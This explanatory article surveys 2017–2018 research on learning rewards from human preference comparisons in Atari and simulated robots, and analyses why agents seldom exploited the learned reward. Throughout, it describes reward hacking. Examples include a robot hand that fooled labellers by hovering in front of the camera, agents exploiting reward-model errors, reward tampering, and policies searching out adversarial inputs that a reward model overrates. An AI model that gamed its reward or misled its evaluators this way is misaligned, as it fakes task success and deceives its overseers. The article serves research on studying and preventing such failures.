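# Learning rewards from human preferences in Atari and simulated robotics, 2017–2018, and why agents rarely gamed them

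## How an agent learns a reward from people's comparisons

Reward learning from human preferences trains an agent on a task for which nobody has written a scoring rule. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains to maximise the reward this model outputs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method in 2017 and 2018 on Atari games and simulated robots. A reward model trained on a few thousand judgements will contain errors, and the agent gains from any error that makes its reward too high, but these agents seldom exploited the errors for long. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, saw some agents play worse for a while as their predicted reward rose, but they found persistent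 exploitation only when they stopped supplying new judgements.

### Agents, games and simulated robots

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image, and sends back an action, such as a push on a joystick. In ordinary RL the environment also returns a number, the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the network that takes in observations and chooses actions, so that the total reward grows.

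Atari 2600 games became a standard testing ground for RL after *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that emulates the console for a learning program. The agent receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses from 18 joystick moves. Its reward at each step is typically the change in the game score. The simulated robots ran in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a general-purpose physics engine for jointed structures that interact with their surroundings (MuJoCo, *Overview*). The 2017 experiments used eight small MuJoCo control tasks, including a one-legged hopper, a swimmer, an arm that reaches for a dot and a pendulum to keep upright.

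Both test beds come with their own reward, the game score in Atari and a benchmark formula in simulated robotics, but this true reward was hidden from the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) blacked out the score area of the Atari screen so that the agent couldn't read its reward there, and in the racing game Enduro they also blanked out the speedometer. They stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or finished a game. They also removed the rule that ends a robot's episode when it falls over, because ending the episode there would reveal that falling is bad. They replaced the rule with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons, like the rest of the reward.

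### The training loop

At the start of the loop, the policy plays the game or moves the robot, the reward model assigns a predicted reward to every step, and a standard RL algorithm updates the policy to earn more of it. Unlike in ordinary RL, the reward keeps changing as the reward model learns, so Christiano and colleagues picked policy-gradient methods, which shift the policy directly toward actions that led to high reward and cope fairly well with such changes. Ibarz and colleagues had comparable success with deep Q-learning, a quite different algorithm in which a network estimates the future reward of each possible action, so the method does not depend on one choice of algorithm.

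Meanwhile, a second process cuts the recorded behaviour into clips one to two seconds long and chooses pairs of them to show to a person. In 2017 it drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. To focus human effort where the reward model was least certain, it kept the pairs for which several copies of the model differed most in their predictions of which clip the person would prefer. This rule was crude and made the results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues saw no benefit from it and chose clips at random.

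Then a person compares the two clips. Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, and they took three to five seconds on an average pair. Their instructions were to select the clip in which better things happen, judging only what they could see in it, regardless of how the agent had got into that situation. A short guide for each task explained what counted as better. In Space Invaders, shooting enemy ships is good and getting shot is very bad; for the hopper, moving to the right matters most and height breaks ties. Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging clips of it. They could answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

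Each remaining judgement is a label. A third process refits the reward model to these labels and sends the updated model to the agent. The agent then trains on the new model's rewards, and the next clips come from its new behaviour.

The first batch of labels came from comparing clips of an untrained policy acting at random. Labeling continued throughout training at a falling rate. In the Atari runs, the rate after $T$ frames was roughly proportional to $5\cdot10^6/(T+5\cdot10^6)$, so it halved by five million frames and fell to a tenth of its starting value by 45 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a decent reward model early on and some labels left for the new situations that a better player reaches. They trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones carried enough weight.

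In this arrangement, online labelling, people's judgements reached the agent after a delay. Ibarz and colleagues trained the agent in rounds of 100,000 steps on a fixed reward model, and retrained the reward model after each round. When people did the labelling, new labels arrived about every six hours, or every twelve rounds. The agent could therefore train for some 1.2 million steps before anyone judged its latest behaviour, which gave it plenty of time to stumble on an error in the reward model. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that a person had to review only around 0.1% of an agent's behaviour, and the network extrapolated the reward for the rest.

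### From comparisons to numbers

A label records which of two clips is better. The agent needs a number at every step. To get from one to the other, both teams used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ for the predicted reward at step $t$, given observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ (the Atari reward models used the last four frames and ignored the action). Add up the predictions over a clip $\sigma$ to get its total, $\hat R(\sigma)$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

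$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 in clip 1 and to 1 in clip 2. Since $e^2\approx 7.39$ and $e^1\approx 2.72$, the model predicts that a fraction $7.39/(7.39+2.72)\approx 0.73$, or 73%, of judgements will favour clip 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal sums give 50%. The Elo rating system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

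To train the network, one needs a measure of how badly its predictions fit the labels. Both teams used the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{labels}} \big(m \ln p + (1-m)\ln(1-p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1, and $m$ encodes the label: 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 for clip 2, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a person who picks clip 1 adds $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$ to the loss. A person who picks clip 2 adds $-\ln 0.27\approx 1.31$. Training then changes the network's weights to shrink the total, which raises the predicted reward of winning clips and lowers that of losing ones, and a surprising label pulls harder than an expected one. In the example, the label for clip 2 would move the gap between the totals with 2.7 times the force of the label for clip 1.

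Comparisons leave much of the reward undetermined. A label constrains only the total reward over a clip, so a network can assign reward to the wrong moment within those 25 steps and still predict the label perfectly. Labels also show which clip is better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same label as comparing 10 and 100, and the network can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include pairs that link the values in between. Asking people for scores would supply the sizes, but Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them, especially in the robot tasks.

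### Safeguards against overfitting

With so few labels, a network can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training set and predicts new comparisons badly. The 2017 system included several safeguards against this.

The system trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three, each on its own random sample of the labels. It put their outputs on a common scale and gave the agent the average, so with three models, an error made by only one counted for a third. For each model, it also held out a fraction $1/e$ of the labels, about 37%, solely for checking. If the loss on these held-out labels rose above 1.5 times the loss on the training labels, the system strengthened a penalty on large network weights, which forces a smoother fit. If the ratio fell below 1.1, it relaxed the penalty.

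Another defence concerns careless labellers. Under the plain formula, a person who clicks the wrong button on an obvious pair does great damage. Take a gap of 10 between the totals: the predicted probability is 99.995%, and a contrary label costs a loss of 10. The network would distort itself to avoid that. So both teams assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, and trained on

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

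which never falls below 5% or rises above 95%. The same wrong click now costs about 3.

Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point or scale, so both teams also normalised the output, to a standard deviation of 0.05 in Atari. This matters because RL algorithms are very sensitive to the size of the reward. Rahtz rebuilt the 2017 system from its description and lost a couple of months to failed runs caused by faulty normalisation of rewards and pixel data (*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, 2018). The reward model's accuracy had looked fine throughout, so high accuracy on labelled clips evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn from the output.

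These safeguards probably don't explain by themselves why the agents rarely exploited the reward model. Exploitation stayed rare when Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble, though they added noise to the input images and a penalty on large predicted rewards. The held-out labels come from the same pool of clips as the training labels, so they test the reward model only on behaviour the agent has already shown, while an agent seeking reward goes on to try new behaviour. The 2017 agents trained on the plain average of the three models' predictions, so they were not penalized for going where the models disagreed. Reward models with the 2018 safeguards still proved exploitable in some games once the labels stopped.

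### The synthetic labeller

In most of the 2018 experiments, and in many of those from 2017, a program compared the clips instead of a person. This synthetic labeller looks up the true score that each clip earned, prefers the clip with the higher score, and declares a tie when the two are equal. It answers at once and costs nothing, so the researchers could repeat runs and vary one thing at a time. The agent still never saw the true score, only what the reward model could infer from comparisons that covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

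A program of this kind is an idealised labeller, and later work made its answers more like a person's. *RIME* (2024) describes one version that calls a tie whenever the two totals are close, and another that flips the correct answer with a fixed probability. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark built around such imperfect labellers, found that existing methods often do poorly when labels are wrong. Much of the good behaviour seen in 2017 and 2018 therefore depended on better labels than people give, though the runs with human labellers mostly scored about the same or somewhat worse.

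### Gaming, and two failures that resemble it

Gaming is behaviour that raises the reward model's output while failing the intended task. Most of the literature calls this reward hacking, which *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines similarly, as exploiting flaws in the reward function without fulfilling the designer's intent. Definitions differ on how much true reward the agent has to lose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is stricter and requires the agent to end up with less true reward than some baseline policy. If an agent's game score falls from 10,000 to 5,000 while its predicted reward rises, the two rewards are hackable, but if the baseline scores 1,000, this is not yet reward hacking in the stricter sense. The fall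 still needs explaining in an account of why agents did or did not exploit a learned reward.

The reward model can cause such a slide. Leike, Martic and Legg explain that as the agent keeps exploring, it reaches situations that no label covers, where the reward model has to extrapolate. If the model predicts too high a reward there, the agent learns to return. In their example from Pong, an agent whose labels had ended early hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. A labeller who compares a clip of this with one of a won point will choose the won point, so more labels can correct the error.

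A robot hand in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) failed differently. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The reward model correctly predicted that labellers would approve of these clips, but they approved because they couldn't judge depth from a flat image. More labels from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Skalse and colleagues cite this case as a robot that tricked the reward model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute it to the limits of what human evaluators can observe, which fits OpenAI's own account better.

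An agent can also perform badly when the labellers see everything and the reward model learns their preferences correctly, because the preferences themselves are the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, labellers marked the agent down for dying, although the game does not deduct points for a death. The agent became passive, which helped it avoid dying but led to a poor score. More labels given under the same badly chosen instruction will keep such an agent passive.

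Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, separately described reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the system that computes its reward, such as the memory that stores it. They considered the known examples somewhat contrived.

The puzzle concerns only exploitation of the reward model, because this is the only failure in which the reward model and the labeller disagree about the same clip. An outsider can detect it using the hidden true score. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the reward that the model predicted and the score that the game recorded over the course of training. If both rise, the agent is learning the game. If both stay flat, it is failing to learn but not exploiting the reward model. If the predicted reward rises while the score falls, the agent is being rewarded for the wrong behaviour. With synthetic labels, the likely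 cause is the reward model, since the labels come from a program that reads the score directly. With human labels, the cause is ambiguous, because a camera angle may have misled the labellers or they may have wanted something other than a high score. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught an agent to drive level with the other cars in Enduro, where the game pays for overtaking, so a low score there showed that the agent was doing what it had been taught.

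Most uses of the method offer no such check, because people learn a reward when they have no true score. As Casper and colleagues note, they then have to judge the reward model by training an agent on it and asking people whether they like the result. This test relies on the same human approval as the training did, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the other. The best-known result of 2017, a simulated hopper that learned to do backflips, was judged this way. Members of the research team supplied the labels, and the evidence of success is a video that looks right.

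## What theory says about when a learned reward is exploited

A reward model can predict people's labels well and still lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Its accuracy is an average over the clips that people compared, but the agent looks for whatever behaviour the model rates highest. If the model overrates a rare behaviour, its average accuracy barely falls, but the agent learns to do that behaviour often. Unlimited labels would solve the problem for a large enough network, as Leike and colleagues point out, but only if they also covered situations the agent hasn't reached yet.

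Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a small example in which adding labels doesn't help. An agent chooses once among four actions, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner fits the weights to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. One label compares the second action with the third, and all the others compare the first with the second. The third action is better than the second by 1, but under the formula a labeller still picks the second about 27% of the time, and no other label corrects the mistake. After such a mistake, the learner typically rates one of the two worst actions highest, and an agent that chooses it gets at least 1 less reward than the best action would give. Averaged over all the labels that people might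 give, the loss is at least 0.1, however many times they compare the first two actions.

The fitted weights converge to the true ones in this case if the error in each direction is weighted by how often the labels test it. A check on held-out labels weights error in much the same way, so it would not reveal a problem. Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic learner, which lowers its estimates for actions that the labels cover thinly. With $n$ labels, its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The 2017 agents made no such adjustment. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also gives no useful guarantee for an agent that simply maximises a fitted reward if the data do not cover what the agent goes on to do. Both results assume a fixed set of labels, as when an agent trains on a frozen reward model.

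### Exploitable in principle

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy reward is completely safe to maximise, or unhackable by their definition. They studied environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random. They proved that a proxy in this setting is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The exception is the trivial case where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

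Their example of a cleaning robot shows how demanding this is. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is safe, because cleaning an extra counted room always makes up for not cleaning the kitchen. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can clean a room with some probability. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 on the proxy and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten earns an average of 0.9 on the proxy and a true reward of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

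A reward model fitted to a few thousand labels has no realistic chance of ranking every policy correctly, so the rewards learned in 2017 and 2018 were almost certainly hackable in this sense. However, the theorem requires a set of policies in which the action probabilities in different states can all vary a little, independently of one another. A network with far fewer weights than the game has states can't vary them independently, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. For restricted sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a finite set always allows some imperfect proxy that is safe, while an infinite set may or may not.

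They also stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly argues that a hackable reward does not determine whether the trained policy does well or badly. Explaining why agents seldom gamed their rewards therefore requires looking at the path that training takes.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that path geometrically. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by its reward. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction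 in which expected reward rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, optimizing the proxy raises both at first.

Then the climb reaches a face, where some frequency hits its limit. Training continues along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Suppose an agent can do $x$ up to 1 unit and $y$ up to 3, the proxy reward is $x+y$, and the true reward is $x-y/2$. Starting from zero, the steepest climb raises $x$ and $y$ equally until both equal 1, where the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 0.5. After that only $y$ can increase, and when it reaches 3, the proxy has risen to 4 and the true reward has fallen to −0.5.

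Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in gridworlds, random environments of up to 512 states and other small artificial problems. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second random one, and they used an exact planning algorithm instead of a neural network. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it can't be applied to Atari, but evidently even strong optimisation of a wrong reward often causes no such drop.

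They also proved that one can stop in time, given an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R_1\|$$

Here $J_1$ is the expected proxy reward, $\eta_i$ lists the frequencies under policy $\pi_i$, and $\|R_1\|$ is the size of the proxy reward, ignoring any part that cannot affect the ranking of policies. Training should end when a given change in behaviour adds too little proxy reward. When training follows the steepest increase in proxy reward, this gain keeps shrinking, so drops become more likely later.

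The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It needs a correct limit $\theta$ on how far the true reward lies from the proxy. If the true reward lies further away, the agent may do as badly as if it had never stopped. The theorem dates from 2023, so nobody applied it to the early Atari agents, but ending a run early for some other reason could have the same effect.

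### A toy example

The geometry doesn't account for how many errors an agent can find or how much reward it gets for doing the task properly. Suppose an agent can go to one good state or to any of a number of bad ones. The good state has a true reward of 2, which the reward model predicts correctly. The bad states have a true reward of 0, but the model adds an independent error to each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent goes wherever the predicted reward is highest, so it games the reward model if any bad state has an error above 2. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states more generally that maximising a proxy can lead to reward hacking if a bad output's proxy reward exceeds that of the truly best output.

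The highest of $n$ such errors averages approximately $(0.2069\ln\ln n+0.942)^4$ (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*). With 10 bad states, this is about 1.5, below the 2 that the good state offers, so the agent usually doesn't game the reward. With 1,000 bad states, it is about 3.2, so the agent does game the reward.

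| Bad states within reach | Average highest error | Average number of errors above 2 | Chance that the agent games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 23 | over 99.9% |

The reward model is equally accurate in all three rows, ranking the good state above a random bad one 97.7% of the time. The rows differ only in the number of chances to find an error.

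Now suppose that a person labels the agent's current behaviour, and each label resets the predicted reward of one bad state to its true value of 0. The agent then moves to the next most overrated state, the person corrects it, and after about 23 corrections the good state has the highest predicted reward. The other 977 or so bad states keep their errors, but none of these errors is large enough to attract the agent. If the person instead labelled bad states in random order, correcting all 23 would take about 960 labels on average. Labelling current behaviour takes far fewer because the agent goes straight to the states whose errors are large enough to mislead it.

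Errors in a real reward model are not independent, because a neural network tends to treat similar screens similarly. If the 1,000 bad states fell into ten groups of 100, each with a single shared error, the agent would game the reward only 21% of the time, the same as with 10 independent states. One label could then correct a whole group. But a label can also make the model worse by shifting the predicted reward of states that nobody has checked. A real network's errors also may not be normally distributed, and if very large errors were more common, gaming would begin with fewer states.

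### What the four explanations predict

A small agent network might be unable to represent the behaviour needed to reach most of the bad states. If it can reach only 10 of the 1,000, it will probably not exploit the reward model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proves a modest version of this idea, that if one set of policies contains another, the largest overestimate of reward in the bigger set is at least as large as in the smaller one. The proof covers only which policies exist, so a search through the bigger set may still miss the worst of them. If the idea holds in practice, larger agents trained on the same frozen reward model should game it more.

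Two things complicate the test. First, Leike and colleagues note that a more capable agent may be more likely to produce surprising behaviour but may also be better at avoiding bad states, and a small network may fail to reach the good state too. Small size is therefore a poor explanation for why an agent did not exploit the reward in games it learned to play well. Second, a larger reward model should make smaller errors, which would reduce gaming, so an experiment that enlarges the agent and the reward model together could show no effect even if agent size matters a great deal.

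Training length matters in the example because the agent must find an overrated state before it can return to it. If it tries bad states in random order, it needs about 44 attempts on average to find one with an error above 2. A run that ends after 10 attempts will usually show no gaming, even though the same agent would have gamed the reward later. So if short training is the explanation, longer runs on a frozen reward model should show the true score rising and then falling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a related theorem about methods that choose among a language model's outputs. Under its conditions, as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward either moves steadily in one direction or has exactly one turning point.

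How much the policy changes is only a rough guide to the danger. In Wahi's counterexample, a policy starts by giving three outputs with equal probability, and the proxy overrates only the second, by 1. Shifting the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% is a large change, but it cuts the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. A much smaller shift, to 33%, 40% and 27%, raises the average overestimate to 0.40. An agent can therefore start gaming the reward early if the overrated behaviour is close to what it already does.

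If online labelling prevented gaming, agents should start gaming the reward when the labels stop, even with the same network, task and length of training, and they should stop when labelling resumes. While labels are arriving, the true score should dip occasionally until someone has judged the new behaviour and the reward model has learned from the correction, so longer delays should produce longer dips. Leike and colleagues call such feedback reactive because it deals with outcomes that have already occurred. In a video game, the only harm from those outcomes is lost time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers some formal support for this explanation by proving that, for its own repair method, the best policy under the corrected proxy earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy.

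Online labelling corrects overrated behaviour, because the agent seeks that out, but it can miss underrated behaviour. If the reward model had judged the good state to be worth −1, however, the agent might never have gone back there, and nobody would have seen a clip of it. The agent would then have scored poorly without gaming the reward. Online labelling can also fail when the agent performs the same trick in every clip. The labeller then sees pairs of equally bad clips, much like the endless comparisons between the two worst actions in Zhu and colleagues' example. The labeller will mark them as equal, and the reward model will learn nothing about how the trick compares with proper play. An agent that keeps acting partly at random is less likely to get stuck this way.

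Finally, an easy task can prevent gaming by giving proper play a high reward. Raising the value of the good state from 2 to 4 cuts the chance of gaming among 1,000 bad states from near certainty to about 3%, because the highest error grows slowly as bad states are added. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, its average for $n$ bad states cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and even a million bad states give an average of only about 4.9. A task can also be easy for the reward model, for instance if a simple feature of the screen reveals what is good. In the example, halving the errors has the same effect as doubling the value of the good state.

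On this explanation, agents should not game the reward model in easy games, even if it is frozen, and gaming should occur mostly in games where good play is rare or hard to recognise. In those harder games, a state that the reward model overrates can cause trouble even if the best state still scores higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that a bad output with a middling proxy reward can stall training if that reward is higher than what the policy currently earns. The agent stays near the bad output for a while and improves only slowly, which could be mistaken for gaming in a plot of the score.

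The four mechanisms can operate together, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. Freezing the reward model can still help separate them. If an agent with the same small network, trained on the same game for no longer than before, starts exploiting the reward model when labelling stops, then the network, the game and the length of training were not enough to prevent it. If the agent doesn't, labelling may have been unnecessary in that game, and the other three mechanisms remain possible explanations.

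### Adversarial screens

In the example, errors are bad luck, but people can also cause errors in a neural network on purpose. Adam Gleave described the usual method on the podcast AXRP (2020). Adding a small perturbation to an existing input drastically changes an image classifier's accuracy. In a well-known case, the input is a picture of a panda and the perturbation looks like white noise. Agents that play games have the same weakness. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* reports that Sandy Huang and colleagues altered frames of Pong in 2017, and that changing a single pixel reliably made a trained agent lose.

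An Atari reward model is also a neural network that looks at screens, so there are presumably altered screens to which it would assign a very high reward. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent can't submit these screens directly. If it could, one would expect gaming everywhere. Huang's team edited the frames themselves, but an Atari agent only moves a joystick, and the game draws the screen. To exploit an adversarial screen, the agent has to find a sequence of moves that makes the game draw it, and for most of these screens there is probably no such sequence. The agent also has little to guide its search. An attacker with the network's weights can calculate which pixels to change, but the agent learns only the rewards for screens it has reached.

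In the toy example, this constraint limits the bad states to images that play can produce, rather than all possible images. This helps explain why a reward model with many adversarial weaknesses could go unexploited in Atari. The constraint also limits what a larger agent network can do, since it has the same joystick actions as a smaller one, though the extra weights may help it learn longer and more precise sequences of moves.

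The constraint weakens as the agent gains control over what the reward model sees. Leike and colleagues expect that an agent in a complex enough environment might learn to craft adversarial inputs, and they contrast a single robot arm with an agent that can act on the whole internet. Even in a game, Super Mario World, players have found a way to execute arbitrary code, and Leike and colleagues note that an agent could in theory use it to give itself a higher score. Presumably it could also draw anything on the screen.

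For a language model, this constraint almost disappears, because the model's output is the reward model's input. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used RL to train a policy to find responses that a reward model scores highly even though they are low-quality and unlike its training data. There are also far more possible texts than screens an Atari game can show. If the toy example had a million bad states, about 23,000 would have errors above 2, so correcting them one at a time would take several times as many labels as people gave in a typical Atari run.

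Better reward models may not stop agents from exploiting them. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 post from the research organisation FAR.AI, points to successful attacks on game-playing systems that are superhuman in ordinary play, and warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance. Leike and colleagues thought that better reward models could in principle solve gaming, but said that uncertainty about whether this would work in practice was possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

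## The training runs of 2017 and 2018

To judge the four explanations, readers need to know how large the networks were, how long they trained, who supplied the labels and what the researchers measured. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, and also taught them a few behaviours for which no score existed. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used Atari games again, with a different learning algorithm and recordings of expert play.

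### Eight robot tasks

In five of the eight robot tasks, a simulated hopper, two-legged walker, swimmer, half-cheetah or four-legged ant had to travel to the right. In the other three, an arm had to reach for a dot, a cart had to keep a pendulum upright, and a cart had to keep a double pendulum upright. For each task, Christiano and colleagues trained one agent on 700 human labels. For comparison, they trained agents on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels and on the true reward, with five runs of each. A quarter of the labels in a run came from comparisons between clips of an untrained policy. A person took three to five seconds per judgement, so 700 labels took between 35 minutes and an hour.

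With 700 labels, Christiano and colleagues achieved average results that nearly matched those of training on the true reward in all eight tasks, but training was less stable and results varied more between runs. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents given the true reward, possibly because the reward model assigned some reward to any behaviour that usually precedes high reward, so the agents were rewarded earlier. The scale of the rewards or a bonus for varied actions may also explain the difference. If earlier reward is the explanation, the reward model's errors about individual moments helped the agents, so errors in a learned reward don't necessarily lead to gaming.

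Human labels ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective, depending on the task. The exception was the ant, where human labels worked much better. People were told to prefer clips in which the ant stood upright. The benchmark's reward formula also includes a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Because time was short, a member of the research team provided the labels for two of the eight human-labelled runs, those on the arm and the half-cheetah. Progress on the hopper was irregular because one contractor strayed from the labelling schedule.

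Persistent gaming would have lowered average scores well below those of agents trained on the true reward, so it can't have been both common and damaging to scores in these tasks. A brief drop in score from gaming in one of five runs would hardly show, because averaging shrinks it to a fifth of its size.

### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Christiano and colleagues trained one agent per game on 5,500 human labels. They also trained agents on synthetic labels and on the true score, averaging three runs for each amount of synthetic labels and three for the true score. The synthetic amounts included 3,300 and 5,500. The paper's description of the Atari runs repeats the robot figures of 350, 700 and 1,400, evidently by mistake, since it later discusses results with 3,300. The first 500 labels compared clips of random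 play. The researchers trained the reward model on these labels for 200 passes before the agent began to learn, because an agent that starts with an untrained reward model may learn a bad policy and never unlearn it.

In Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough for agents to match or nearly match those trained on the true score. Agents in Seaquest and Qbert eventually came close to matching them too, but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents never matched those trained on the true score, but they improved a great deal and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

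Agents trained with 5,500 human labels often did only about as well as agents trained with 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because labellers made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and they labelled in bursts, which concentrated the labels in a few kinds of situation. With human labels, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

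In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human labels outscored one trained by the same algorithm on the true score. An agent steering at random seldom overtakes a car, so it rarely earns any points to learn from, and the synthetic labeller had little to reward. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

Accounts of Breakout differ. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues listed it with Qbert as a game where the method "failed to work at all". Christiano and colleagues counted it as a substantial improvement in their paper, with a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels. Ibarz and colleagues later reported that the 2017 agents scored 20 with either 3,300 or 5,500 labels, so the score of 50 must have taken more. An expert game tester averaged 38. Christiano and colleagues plotted only the true score, so their results can't show whether the reward model was giving high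 rewards for bad play or the agent was slow to learn.

The procedure was cheap. A machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month to rent, and an Atari run took about a day and cost about $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The researchers therefore had little reason to end the labelling early to save money, though they might have if they had needed expensive experts.

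### Behaviours without a score

The team also taught agents three behaviours that had no existing reward function, and provided the labels itself. The hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again. Its training used 900 labels, which took a person less than an hour to give, and about 70 hours of simulated experience.

OpenAI compared this with writing a reward by hand, which took the researchers two hours. Their formula was

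$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1w + 0.05s)$$

where $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is height, $w$ measures how hard the motors push in the direction in which the joints are already moving, and $s$ is backward speed. An agent trained on this formula did learn to flip, though less elegantly. The formula pays for spinning and leaves out landing altogether, so it's a proxy reward with an obvious gap.

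With 800 labels, again in under an hour, the half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. The third behaviour was to keep level with other cars in Enduro. It took about 1,300 labels and 4 million frames, less than a tenth of a normal Atari run. The agent stayed almost exactly level for much of the race but faltered when the background changed. Under the written guide, labellers could also accept having no other cars around. An agent could therefore have satisfied the guide by staying on an empty stretch of road, without learning to keep pace with other cars. Christiano and colleagues don't describe such behaviour, but the task had no hidden score that could have revealed it.

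### How demonstrations entered the training

A beginner at Montezuma's Revenge almost never scores, so a labeller has no basis for choosing between clips of its play. Labels also convey information slowly, at a rate Ibarz and colleagues estimated at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. They therefore added demonstrations, which were recordings of an expert tester playing three to nine games of each title. At the agent's speed of 15 steps a second, these recordings last from about 12 minutes, for Breakout and Private Eye, to 84 minutes for Qbert. By comparison, 6,800 labels take about nine hours at the team's assumed rate of 750 an hour.

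The agent first trained only on the recordings, while the reward model still output small random values. It then played the game, and the labeller compared 500 pairs of clips from this play. After the reward model had trained on those labels, the agent trained on the recordings again for three times as long, now with rewards based on the labeller's comparisons. The main loop then ran for 500 rounds.

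Through all of these rounds the agent went on learning from the recordings. Ibarz and colleagues used a variant of their algorithm called deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). Write $Q(o,a)$ for the network's estimate of the future reward from action $a$ after observation $o$. DQfD adds a penalty for every recorded step:

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(o,a) + m(a)\big] - Q(o,a_E)$$

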